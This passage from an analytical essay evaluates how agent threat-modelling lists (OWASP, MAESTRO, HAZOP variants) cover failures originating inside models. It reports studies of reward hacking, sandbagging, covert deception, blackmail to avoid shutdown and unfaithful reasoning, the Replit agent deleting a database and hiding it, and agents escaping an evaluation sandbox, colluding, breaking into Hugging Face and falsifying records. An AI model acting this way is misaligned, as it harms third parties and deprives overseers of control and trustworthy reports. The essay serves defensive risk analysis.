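The diagram also goes out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance article describes developers who add tools or change instructions long after the original analysis, and adding a twenty-first tool to an agent creates 20 new pairs of tools. TITO can compare the threats before and after each code change and block the change if it introduces a serious threat. But it reads only code, and according to the article it covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers in depth.

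A run-time check also needs access to the whole path. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a dangerous task that several agents carry out in pieces, each with its own monitor. Even if a single agent carried out every piece, its monitor might not be able to infer what they add up to. Splitting the task among agents adds a second problem, because each monitor has access only to its own agent's piece. A monitor with access to every agent's context would solve this second problem, but the agents may belong to different companies, which would have to let an outsider read all of their agents' contexts.

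## Failures that originate inside the model

A monitor that could read every agent's context would still look for harm in what passes between parts. A language model can also cause harm because of what it learned in training, even when every interface works as specified and nobody attacks the agent. For instance, the invoice agent might mark disputed invoices as settled because its training rewarded closed cases, even though every message was correctly formatted and came from its stated sender.

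### Five failures and five experiments

Researchers have produced several such failures in tests. The experiments below used models from 2025 or earlier, since replaced by newer ones. They show that each failure can occur, but their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

The first is reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It tested OpenAI's o3 on automatically scored tasks and found cheating in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed probably because o3 could read the scoring code in the first set. In one run, o3 had to make a program faster. Instead, it returned the correct answer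 that the scoring software had already calculated and stopped the software from timing it properly. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that produced good results in training but differs from the one its developers intended, and then pursues it competently in new situations. The standard example is a game-playing program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the end.

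Evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because nobody can list all the aims that fit their training. The closest large experiment is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the training tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

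In another version, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost constantly, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Two models can therefore behave alike in training and differ greatly elsewhere. This isn't a textbook case of goal misgeneralisation, since the training rewarded bad behaviour from the start.

Strategic deception means misleading people to achieve an aim. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Across 26 kinds of test, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time. After OpenAI trained it to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may not be real,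 because the models often noted that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

The fourth failure is that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers told the model to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test. These figures show a correlation and rely on the model's own statements, but the study by Schoen and colleagues provides causal evidence of an effect in the same direction.

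A model can also underperform on purpose. In one of Schoen and colleagues' tests, o3 came across a document stating that a model might not be released if it scored too high in chemistry, and it reasoned that it should get some answers wrong. A developer who relied on a score lowered this way would underestimate the model's capabilities.

A model's stated reasoning may not reflect why it acted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, tested this with pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in each pair contained a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted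 way to cheat. The models used it on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six kinds of task they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

### T7 read closely

The nearest entry in OWASP's longer list is T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors. OWASP's summary table describes failures without an attacker, while the navigator, which contains the six questions, begins with an attacker. In the navigator, attackers exploit "AI's tendency to bypass constraints to achieve goals", among other things. That tendency is itself a model-internal failure, but it appears there only as something an attacker can use.

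The navigator's five scenarios support the table's version, because none of them mentions an attacker:

- A trading agent breaks rules to meet profit targets.
- An agent alters its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, and claims to have impaired vision.
- A military drone in a simulation treats an order to abort as an obstacle to its mission.
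- An agent trades shares on confidential news of a merger.

These are weaker evidence than the experiments above. OWASP says that the drone "reportedly" behaved this way, but the US Air Force officer who told the story in 2023 later explained that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation took place. OWASP presents the CAPTCHA story as real-world deception, but it comes from a test of GPT-4 before its 2023 release. All five experiments above were available when version 1.1 came out in December 2025, yet the entry refers only generally to work by Anthropic and OpenAI and calls the threat "at an early stage".

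OWASP is also inconsistent about hallucination. The threat model's summary table separates misaligned behaviour (T7) from hallucination (T5), attributing the first to advanced reasoning and the second to error, but its introduction describes the two as overlapping. A team that finds a false statement in an agent's report may therefore be unsure which category to file it under. The difference matters because a second source can correct an error, whereas a model that is hiding something may also do so elsewhere.

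The recommended defences mostly fit an agent that misbehaves on its own. They include training the model to refuse harmful tasks, restricting what it may do, and asking a person to confirm high-risk actions. OWASP also suggests looking for deception by checking whether the agent behaves consistently and whether its outputs match the expected reasoning.

The experiments give reasons to doubt both checks. A model that recognises tests could behave consistently in every test and differently afterwards. Comparing an output with the model's reasoning reveals little if the reasoning leaves out the actual cause of the output. Restrictions on payments, such as the list of verified accounts, have neither weakness, because they don't rely on the model's behaviour in tests or its stated reasoning.

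Another problem with OWASP's decision path is that a team with a fixed workflow would drop T7 along with T8. Suppose the company replaces the invoice agent with a workflow in which the model only labels each invoice "valid" or "disputed" and gives a reason. The model can still give a false reason or label invoices more carefully when it detects signs of a test.

### Rogue agents and the Replit deletion

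The shorter Top 10 deals with such failures under ASI10, Rogue Agents. The one-sentence definition in Sotiropoulos's slides covers only "compromised or malicious agents". A later slide broadens this to an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and gives three causes: repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components. Injections and compromised components begin outside the model. Drift could begin inside it, but the slide does not explain how.

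The full entry goes further, judging by *OWASP ASI10*, a summary from PointGuard AI, which sells protection for agents. The summary lists scheming, in which an agent appears compliant while pursuing hidden objectives, and reward hacking, in which an agent games the metrics it has been given. In one scenario, an agent assigned to cut a company's costs deletes the backups because that saves the most money.

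ASI10 therefore names two of the five failures outright, more than T7 does. But PointGuard AI explains that the entry concerns the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge, and leaves the initial intrusion to other entries. This helps a team contain a rogue agent but does little to help it predict how its agent might become one. *Rogue agents*, a training course from the security company Snyk, adds that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable, so rules that check actions one at a time may miss the pattern. In the backup case, though, such a rule would be enough if someone had thought to forbid deleting backups.

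The longer list puts the Replit deletion under supply chain attacks, while the launch post for the Top 10 lists it under rogue agents, which shows how uncertain the boundaries of these entries are. Different publication dates cannot explain the discrepancy, because both documents came out in December 2025 and Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the update to the longer list as "synchronised" with the Top 10.

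The documents emphasise different parts of the same event. The causes in the longer list include the weak separation of test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox, and prompts that nobody validated. All three are faults in the scaffold or its surroundings. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted the database while carrying it out, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting what it had done. The slides quote Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it".

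The choice of label affects what a team does next. For supply chain attacks, OWASP recommends signing software components, keeping an inventory of them and restricting untrusted tools, none of which would have prevented a hallucinated task. It also recommends sandboxing, which could have protected the real database. A team that chose the "rogue agents" label would look for changes in behaviour, but the database might be gone before it noticed any.

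T7 covers deception, but its summary table excludes hallucinations, and the episode began with one. It would be simpler to describe the incident as two deviations, using SHARD's five guidewords. The delete command was a commission, because nobody intended it, and the later report was a wrong value. Without having to decide whether the agent was lying, a team could then treat the two separately, by blocking deletions in production and by comparing the agent's reports with the database's own records.

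### What MAESTRO puts in its model layer

Huang criticises earlier frameworks for not covering goals that become misaligned with an agent's purpose. Layer 1, which contains the model, would be the natural place to cover them, but the six threats listed there are the attacks already described. None of them covers a model that learned an unintended aim from clean data.

Other layers come closer to covering these failures. Layer 7 includes agents that deny actions they performed, which could cover a deceptive model. Layer 5 includes agents "designed to avoid triggering alerts". A model that behaves better during tests would have much the same effect, although "designed" suggests that somebody built the agent to do this. Layer 6 includes decisions that nobody can explain, but only for AI agents used as security tools. The cross-layer list includes misaligned goals that spread from one agent to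 another, but doesn't explain how the first agent came to have such a goal.

OWASP's multi-agent guide later added alignment to its description of layer 1, but a team still has to work out which alignment failures to look for.

The next table compares the five failures with the published lists. "Named" means an entry describes the failure itself. "Broad heading" means a wider or neighbouring entry could include it.

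| Failure | T1–T17 | Agentic Top 10 | MAESTRO (2025) | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Broad heading (T7) | Named (ASI10) | Absent; its entry on manipulated metrics needs an adversary | Absent |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Broad heading (T7) | Broad heading (ASI10) | Broad heading (spreading misaligned goals) | Absent |
| Strategic deception | Named (T7) | Named (ASI10) | Broad heading (agents that deny their actions) | Broad heading (repudiation) |
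| Different behaviour under test | Broad heading (T7) | Broad heading (ASI10) | Broad heading (evasion of detection) | Absent |
| Stated reasoning that hides the cause | Broad heading (T8, opaque decisions) | Broad heading (ASI09, fake explanations) | Broad heading (unexplained decisions by security agents) | Absent |

Only three of the 20 cells contain a named failure, and 12 contain a broad heading. Some of those 12 are marked generously. ASI09, for example, concerns attackers who use fake explanations to win a person's approval, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' study gave incomplete explanations without any attacker. Another reader could easily mark that cell as absent. The extensions discussed earlier improve coverage a little, since Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's metric overfitting is a form of reward hacking.

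### Naming a failure and decomposing it

A list that includes "reward hacking" can alert a team to a failure it would otherwise have overlooked. To analyse that failure in its own agent, the team also needs to know where it could begin, what would be observably different, and which control would act on that difference. The team can answer these questions by dividing the failure into parts.

For an ordinary threat, the list helps the team find which parts of the system are involved and where to place controls. OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, for example, applies to the invoice agent's memory store. An attacker writes a false note, the scaffold retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The team can check each step and add a control there, such as recording who wrote each note.

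T7 has no such sequence. Its first steps would have to be something like "the model forms an aim" and "the model decides to conceal it", but the invoice agent has no component that stores aims and no interface that carries decisions to conceal them. The first thing the developers can observe is a payment request or a message to the approver, and a deceptive request may look exactly like an honest one.

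So the practical controls for T7 apply at the ordinary interfaces, such as permission rules and human confirmation. These can be effective, but they don't make the list's coverage easier to judge. If a team marks T7 "addressed" because a person approves payments above 1,000 euros, it has limited one consequence of deception. The model could still mislead the approver or split an improper payment into smaller ones. OWASP doesn't provide a list of the ways a misaligned agent could act for the team to work through.

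Part of the problem can still be broken down, however, because people design the training. For reward hacking, a developer can separate the task, the scoring program, the information that the program checks, and the reward that the model receives. METR's comparison suggests that access to the scoring code matters a great deal, and a developer can block that access as with any ordinary interface. This requires an analysis of the training system, which none of the published lists provides, and the company that runs the invoice agent probably bought its model from someone else.

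### Guidewords inside an underwater vehicle

Safety engineers have tried to extend HAZOP to machine learning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called HILLS and tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock. The vehicle's cameras send images to YOLO, a neural network that recognises and locates objects. Other software uses the location to plan a path.

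HILLS divides the vehicle into three levels and runs a separate HAZOP on each. The top level covers the whole system, including hardware and data transmission. The middle level covers the life cycle of the machine learning model, from collecting data to deployment. The lowest level covers the inside of the neural network. The analysis has 11 nodes in total. These rows from the worksheets give one example from each level:

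| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data transmission | No action | Erratic path | No data from the camera | Acoustic guidance as a backup |
| Life cycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Inaccurate predictions | A person mislabels an image | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable setting in a layer that condenses the image | Choose a different type of layer |

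Qi and colleagues redefined some guidewords for the life cycle, so that "less" refers to an amount of data and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" applies when an outside attacker has altered the data, as in data poisoning. "Incapable" means that people cannot label part of the data. A HILLS study therefore covers both accidents and attacks, which most of the agent lists do only occasionally.

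The middle level is the most convincing because people collect the images, label them and choose the settings. Each node therefore has a purpose that an engineer can state, and a wrong label is a recognisable deviation. The same approach could work for training a language model. Applying the guide word PART OF to the scoring program would lead a team to consider what happens if the program checks only part of the task, which is one route to reward hacking. Applying it to the range of training situations could suggest goal misgeneralisation.

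The lowest level is much weaker. HILLS treats every layer as a node in a network with up to five layers, but groups the layers of a larger network, such as YOLO, into blocks like "feature extraction" and "object detection". The feature extraction block has no specified correct output, so an engineer infers "wrong extraction" from a wrong final answer. In the published rows for this level, the causes are choices that engineers made, such as too few layers, too high a learning rate or an unsuitable setting, rather than behaviours that the network learned.

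The example also leaves out the hardest case, the deep reinforcement learning that the vehicle used to plan its movements. Qi and colleagues analysed only perception, for lack of space. Reward hacking is most likely in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Perception is easier because the network's estimate of the dock's location can be checked against where the dock actually is.

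Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that their way of linking hazards across levels works only in the ideal case where analysts use identical words at each level. They also sketch a network of probabilities to connect causes, threats and remedies, but its numbers are illustrative and its use in practice remains an open problem. The paper does not test whether HILLS finds hazards that an ordinary HAZOP would miss.

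A team cannot know that it has found every hazard at the higher levels, and it might miss hazards there, especially those that begin inside the network. This makes it harder to accept Qi and colleagues' suggestion that a team can skip the inside of the network once it has found and mitigated all hazards at the higher levels.

### Whether a trained model has usable parts

A trained model has little of what a HAZOP requires. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but training determines what the layers do, so an individual layer has no equivalent of the refuelling team's 500 litres per minute.

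OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, both of which describe how their models should behave. A HAZOP team could treat the whole model as one node and use such a document as its design intent. Applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the model's stated reasons gives a sensible deviation, "the model states a reason other than the real one", but the team can recognise it only if it knows the real reason.

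Chen and colleagues solved that problem by planting the cause themselves. The invoice agent's developers could do something similar with pairs of invoices that differ only in the supplier's name. If the model disputes one and accepts the other but never mentions the name, its explanation is incomplete. The method works only for causes that someone thought to vary, so it depends on prior knowledge, like the search for causes in an ordinary HAZOP.

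Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might one day let threat modellers divide the model itself into smaller parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They trained a second network to approximate the model's calculations using "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

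The method also showed that the model explained its own arithmetic incorrectly. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, so an analyst who had only that explanation would have got the mechanism wrong.

These features cannot yet serve as HAZOP nodes. The researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each trace explains only one answer to one prompt. The second network also imposes the division into features, and a different second network could divide the same model differently. Nobody specified what the Texas features should do, so even a perfect trace would describe what happened without identifying a deviation.

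Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives an example closer to a HAZOP parameter. Researchers found internal representations related to recognising that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. In HAZOP's terms, they took "recognition of a test" as the parameter and applied the guide word LESS. They knew which parameter to examine because evaluation awareness was already a concern. So far, interpretability has been better at investigating suspected failures than at providing a complete list of parts to check.

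A more ambitious approach is to train models whose parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the connections in small language models to zero. The remaining connections formed simpler circuits that people could sometimes follow completely. The approach is inefficient, and scaling it up while keeping the circuits understandable remains difficult. After training, researchers also still have to work out what each circuit does, because no one specified its purpose in advance.

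### What a security list undertakes to cover

Most of these gaps are consistent with OWASP's stated scope. OWASP defines threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", and describes the Top 10 as covering the most critical *security* risks. On that definition, there is little reason for either list to include a model that cheats on its own. OWASP could have left out T7, and including it at least alerts security teams to a problem they might otherwise consider someone else's. A longer list would not necessarily help, since researchers cannot yet say which parts of a model to inspect.

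The Microsoft AI Red Team's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, from April 2025, draws the boundary more clearly by sorting failures into security and safety. Security failures affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures concern responsible use and harm to users or society. The safety failures include hallucinations, misinterpreted instructions and agents that put their objectives ahead of users' safety. A team can therefore see that it still has safety failures to address after it has dealt with security. But the taxonomy has no heading for reward hacking or strategic deception, and separating safety from security does not by itself divide a model into parts.

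The separation also has a drawback, because one event can belong to both halves. If the invoice agent sends money to the wrong account, its developers may not know for days whether the cause was an attacker, a misreading or something the model learned to do. The payment rules have to work in the meantime. OWASP seems to have moved towards this view. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026), OWASP's report on the state of agentic security argues that safety and security cannot remain separate disciplines once AI systems can act autonomously and use tools.

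That position weakens the defence based on scope. An organisation that considers safety and security inseparable can still publish a security-only list, but it needs to tell readers which safety failures the list leaves out. OWASP already refers readers to other guides for ordinary web and machine learning threats. For model-internal failures, it could state that T7 and ASI10 are reminders to do a separate analysis, and that restricting an agent's permissions does not reveal what the model learned.

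## What revisions and incidents show about coverage

The first version of OWASP's agentic threat list, from February 2025, had 15 threats, and version 1.1 added two more in December 2025. MAESTRO grew from seven layers to ten between February 2025 and June 2026. These revisions are evidence of what the earlier versions lacked, although the reason for each change matters more than the number of entries.

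### New technology and repaired omissions

Changes in technology partly explain the addition of T16, on the abuse of agent protocols. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025, two months after OWASP's first version, so that version could hardly have covered attacks on it. The Model Context Protocol is a less clear case because it already existed, though Anthropic had released it only three months before the first version, in November 2024.

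OWASP corrected an earlier decision about scope when it added T17, on supply chains. Attackers had been corrupting software components for years before anyone built agents on language models. OWASP knew that agents made the problem worse, but had initially left it to the LLM list and planned more research on the "compounding agentic effect".

For ten months, the agentic list had no entry for a poisoned component. Teams that followed OWASP's advice to use the LLM list as well did have one, though OWASP had not written it with agents in mind. Later, in March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into one such component, the LiteLLM package, which connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. Help Net Security reports that the backdoor was available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads.

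OWASP left the supply chain entry out of the first version of its list, even though contributors already knew about the risk. A team therefore can't easily argue that the list was complete when OWASP published it and only needed regular updates for new technology.

The number of entries also does not reflect some revisions. T9, on impersonation, now includes the theft of a persistent agent identity, and OWASP's example is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft announced in May 2025. OWASP must therefore have widened T9 after the first version without adding an entry. A list could stay at 17 entries for years while its contributors fitted each new attack into an existing entry, so a stable total would not show that the list was complete. The two additions show only that the first version lacked at least two of version 1.1's 17 threats, or about 12%.

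MAESTRO's revision is harder to count because it changed the decomposition. The cross-cutting layers that the Cloud Security Alliance now emphasises include monitoring and identity management. Companies did both long before 2025, so new technology can only partly explain this emphasis. The invoice agent has the same parts as before June 2026, but the Alliance now divides them differently. A team that had marked all seven old layers complete would need to review its findings before marking all ten new ones complete.

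### Incidents for nearly every category

In June 2026, OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a report on the threats to AI agents and the rules that govern them. According to Help Net Security, the previous year's edition described plausible threats, whereas this one includes evidence for nearly every category of agentic risk. The evidence consists of breach reports, vendors' security advisories and CVEs, which are public records of known software vulnerabilities.

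This is a clear improvement on the Top 10's launch post from December 2025. In that post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues called the ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but gave no example of insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

The types of evidence differ in strength. A breach report describes something that happened to a victim, while a CVE or an advisory describes an exploitable flaw. Researchers often report such flaws before any attacker uses them. The five agent projects with the most advisories have 118 between them, which shows that developers make these mistakes but not how often the mistakes cause harm. One incident can also count as evidence for several categories, since OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten.

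Even if every category had a hundred confirmed breaches, this would show only that the categories are relevant. Completeness requires a different test:

- Relevance: for every category, there is at least one incident that fits it.
- Completeness: for every incident, there is at least one category that fits it.

A list whose only category is prompt injection would pass the relevance test after one matching incident, yet it would omit everything else that can go wrong with an agent. Anyone who runs this test looks for incidents that match the list, so they have no reason to look at incidents that match nothing on it.

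The completeness test would be too easy to pass if the list had entries as broad as "tool misuse", so a useful match should also identify the incident's cause or a control that would have prevented it. The test is also limited to incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so a list that passes may still omit failures that have yet to happen.

OWASP has collected enough data to attempt such a test of completeness for its LLM list. The software security company ReversingLabs reports that the 2026 ranking is based on 6,639 incidents. Automated classifiers selected these from 7,714 records, leaving out 1,075 that were too vague to sort or test. The test would need the number of selected incidents that fit none of the ten categories.

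### The break-in at Hugging Face

A single well-documented incident can also test a list, though it cannot show what proportion of incidents the list covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each task required an agent to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

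OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how these arrangements failed. The agents could install software through a shared package service, and they found a way to leave messages for one another there. They exploited weaknesses in the service to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further weaknesses to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and no person directed them to take any of these actions.

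OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks, but expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, adds in a summary that some agents sought solutions to particular tasks, while others sought credentials or shared computing resources.

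OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling it a primary driver of the incident. The difference affects what a developer should protect, since hiding the solutions would not stop an agent from tampering with the scorer. On either account, the agents were reward hacking, and they gained nothing by it because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to bypass.

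These accounts of motive need some caution. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 transcripts, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that the team describes as often unreliable. The transcripts include the written reasoning of the agents being studied, but the experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that such reasoning can leave out the actual cause of an action.

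### Which entries fit the case

The next table compares the main events with OWASP's two agentic lists and the 2025 version of MAESTRO. The judgements are illustrative, as in the earlier comparisons.

| What happened | Closest entries | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to gain more access | T3 Privilege Compromise; ASI03; MAESTRO's privilege escalation and lateral movement | Good |
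| Agents cheated on their tasks and worked together outside them | ASI10 Rogue Agents | Good |
| Agents adopted aims from other agents | MAESTRO's spreading misaligned goals | Good |
| Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions | T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors; T8 Repudiation | Loose, because T8 mostly concerns poor logging |
| Heavy use by agents made the package service crash | T4 Resource Overload; ASI08 | Loose, because nobody set out to overload it |
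| Agents turned the package service into a message board | T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | Loose, because T16 concerns protocols built for agents |
| Impossible tasks and earlier training made the cheating more likely | None | None |

Some of the good matches depend on reading the definitions broadly. T3's short definition refers to attackers, but OWASP writes elsewhere in the document that agentic AI itself "will exploit any misconfigurations or gaps in dynamic access". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises ASI10 as covering "compromised or malicious agents" that, among other things, collude. Nobody had compromised these agents, and "malicious" is a poor description of an agent trying to raise its test score. But collusion describes the events well, and PointGuard AI's fuller summary of ASI10 includes reward hacking.

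MAESTRO's entry on spreading goals fits one episode almost exactly. An agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its task did not allow harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued. OWASP's T12, on poisoned communication between agents, matches less well because it involves an attacker who manipulates the messages, whereas these messages were genuine. Some agents that read the board also refused to join in.

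A team that used OWASP's decision path before the evaluation might never have reached the relevant multi-agent entries. The sixth question is whether the system relies on multiple interacting agents. The team could reasonably have answered "no", which removes T12 to T14, because OpenAI had designed these agents to work separately. The memory question has the same problem. According to OpenAI, agents in training often began by leaving notes in shared infrastructure as external memory, although nobody had given them a memory store for that purpose.

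The questions assume that the developers' design determines the system's parts, but these agents added a memory and a communication channel while they were running. A HAZOP team could have applied the guide word AS WELL AS to the package service and considered what it might carry besides packages, but only if the team had included the service as a node and considered that agents might communicate through it. One OpenAI team had observed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident involving the service in early July did not realise what the messages meant.

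### What no entry explains

The lists describe most of what the agents did but do little to explain why. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If difficulty had played no part, the two percentages should have been similar. The agents that reasoned for longest were also the most likely to take part. This is only a correlation, but it suggests giving agents an acceptable way to stop when they cannot complete a task, as a precaution.

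Neither OWASP's 17 threats nor MAESTRO's 55 entries include impossible tasks. OWASP's recommended defences against T7 include training the model to refuse harmful tasks, but the tasks here were authorised, and some were unsolvable. OpenAI is now expanding its use of scoring programs that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Training had also made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It also believes that the unauthorised messages developed from training in which agents had used an official collaboration tool.

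The lists can still be useful for such an incident. OWASP recommends continuous monitoring of behaviour and controlled hosting against rogue agents, and both would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. OpenAI also found that its production scaffold and system prompt can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation by a factor of more than 100.

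So a team could have chosen useful controls from the lists without understanding the cause, but the lists would not have led it to look for unsolvable tasks or examine which behaviour the training had rewarded. For Hugging Face, the same event was mostly an ordinary intrusion, though unusually fast and well coordinated, and OWASP refers readers to other guides for ordinary weaknesses. Whether an incident fits a list therefore also depends on whose system the team is analysing.

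A wider test could draw on more cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how the behaviour arose from training and deployment. If companies also recorded which framework entries each incident fitted, the logs would show how often an incident fitted none.

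METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) places each incident on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection. Neither scale refers to components, so teams can compare incidents that involve quite different software, but they can't tell which interface needs a control. The scales also reveal little about honest mistakes. An invoice agent that misread a decimal comma would score zero on both, even if it overpaid by 97,000 euros.

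### Estimating what two lists both miss

The overlap between two lists of threats can give a rough estimate of how many threats are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second group. If a third of the second group has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

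For threat lists, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of threats on the two lists, m the number they share, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain about the same proportion of the second list as it does of all threats:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the lists have 20 and 15 threats and share 10. The first list then contains two-thirds of the second. Its 20 threats should therefore be about two-thirds of the total, which gives

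N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different threats, so an estimated five are missing from both. The earlier figure of one in 400 for paired HAZOP teams depends on the same assumption of independence.

Lists that share authors or sources are not independent. Imagine that the contributors to the second list found ten threats by themselves, five of which were also on the first list, and then copied five more from the first list. They would again have 15 threats and an overlap of 10, so the formula would still give 30. But their independent findings give

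N = 20 × 10 / 5 = 40

and the number missing from both lists rises from five to 15. Copying increases the overlap without adding anything new, which makes the two lists look closer to complete.

The estimate can also be too low when nobody copies anything. Suppose there are 60 threats, but half are so obscure that neither group of contributors has heard of them. If both groups draw at random from the 30 well-known ones, the expected overlap is 20 × 15 / 30 = 10, and the estimate is again 30. Together, the two lists would miss 35 threats. The formula correctly estimates the number of threats the contributors could have known about, but that is only half the number that exist.

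The published lists are far from independent, because they share material and their contributors read much of the same research and follow the same well-known incidents. Any estimate from these lists is therefore best treated as a minimum, provided that the lists have the same scope. Differences in scope inflate the estimate. OWASP, for example, deliberately excludes general software threats, which reduces its overlap with broader lists.

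Analysts would also have to decide which entries count as the same threat. In the example with 20 and 15 threats, if one analyst finds 12 matches and another finds 8, their estimates of the total are 25 and 37.5. Analysts could plausibly disagree that much when entries are as broad as "tool misuse".

The trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues allows a check against a partly known answer. Of the nine relevant OWASP categories, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the same four, so the formula gives

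N = 4 × 4 / 4 = 4

which would mean that there was nothing left to find. In fact, both methods missed the other five. The STRIDE-based method's findings were all among the same four, so using it as well would not have revealed the gap. The comparison ignores anything the methods found outside OWASP's categories, but it shows how badly the estimate can fail when methods have the same blind spots.

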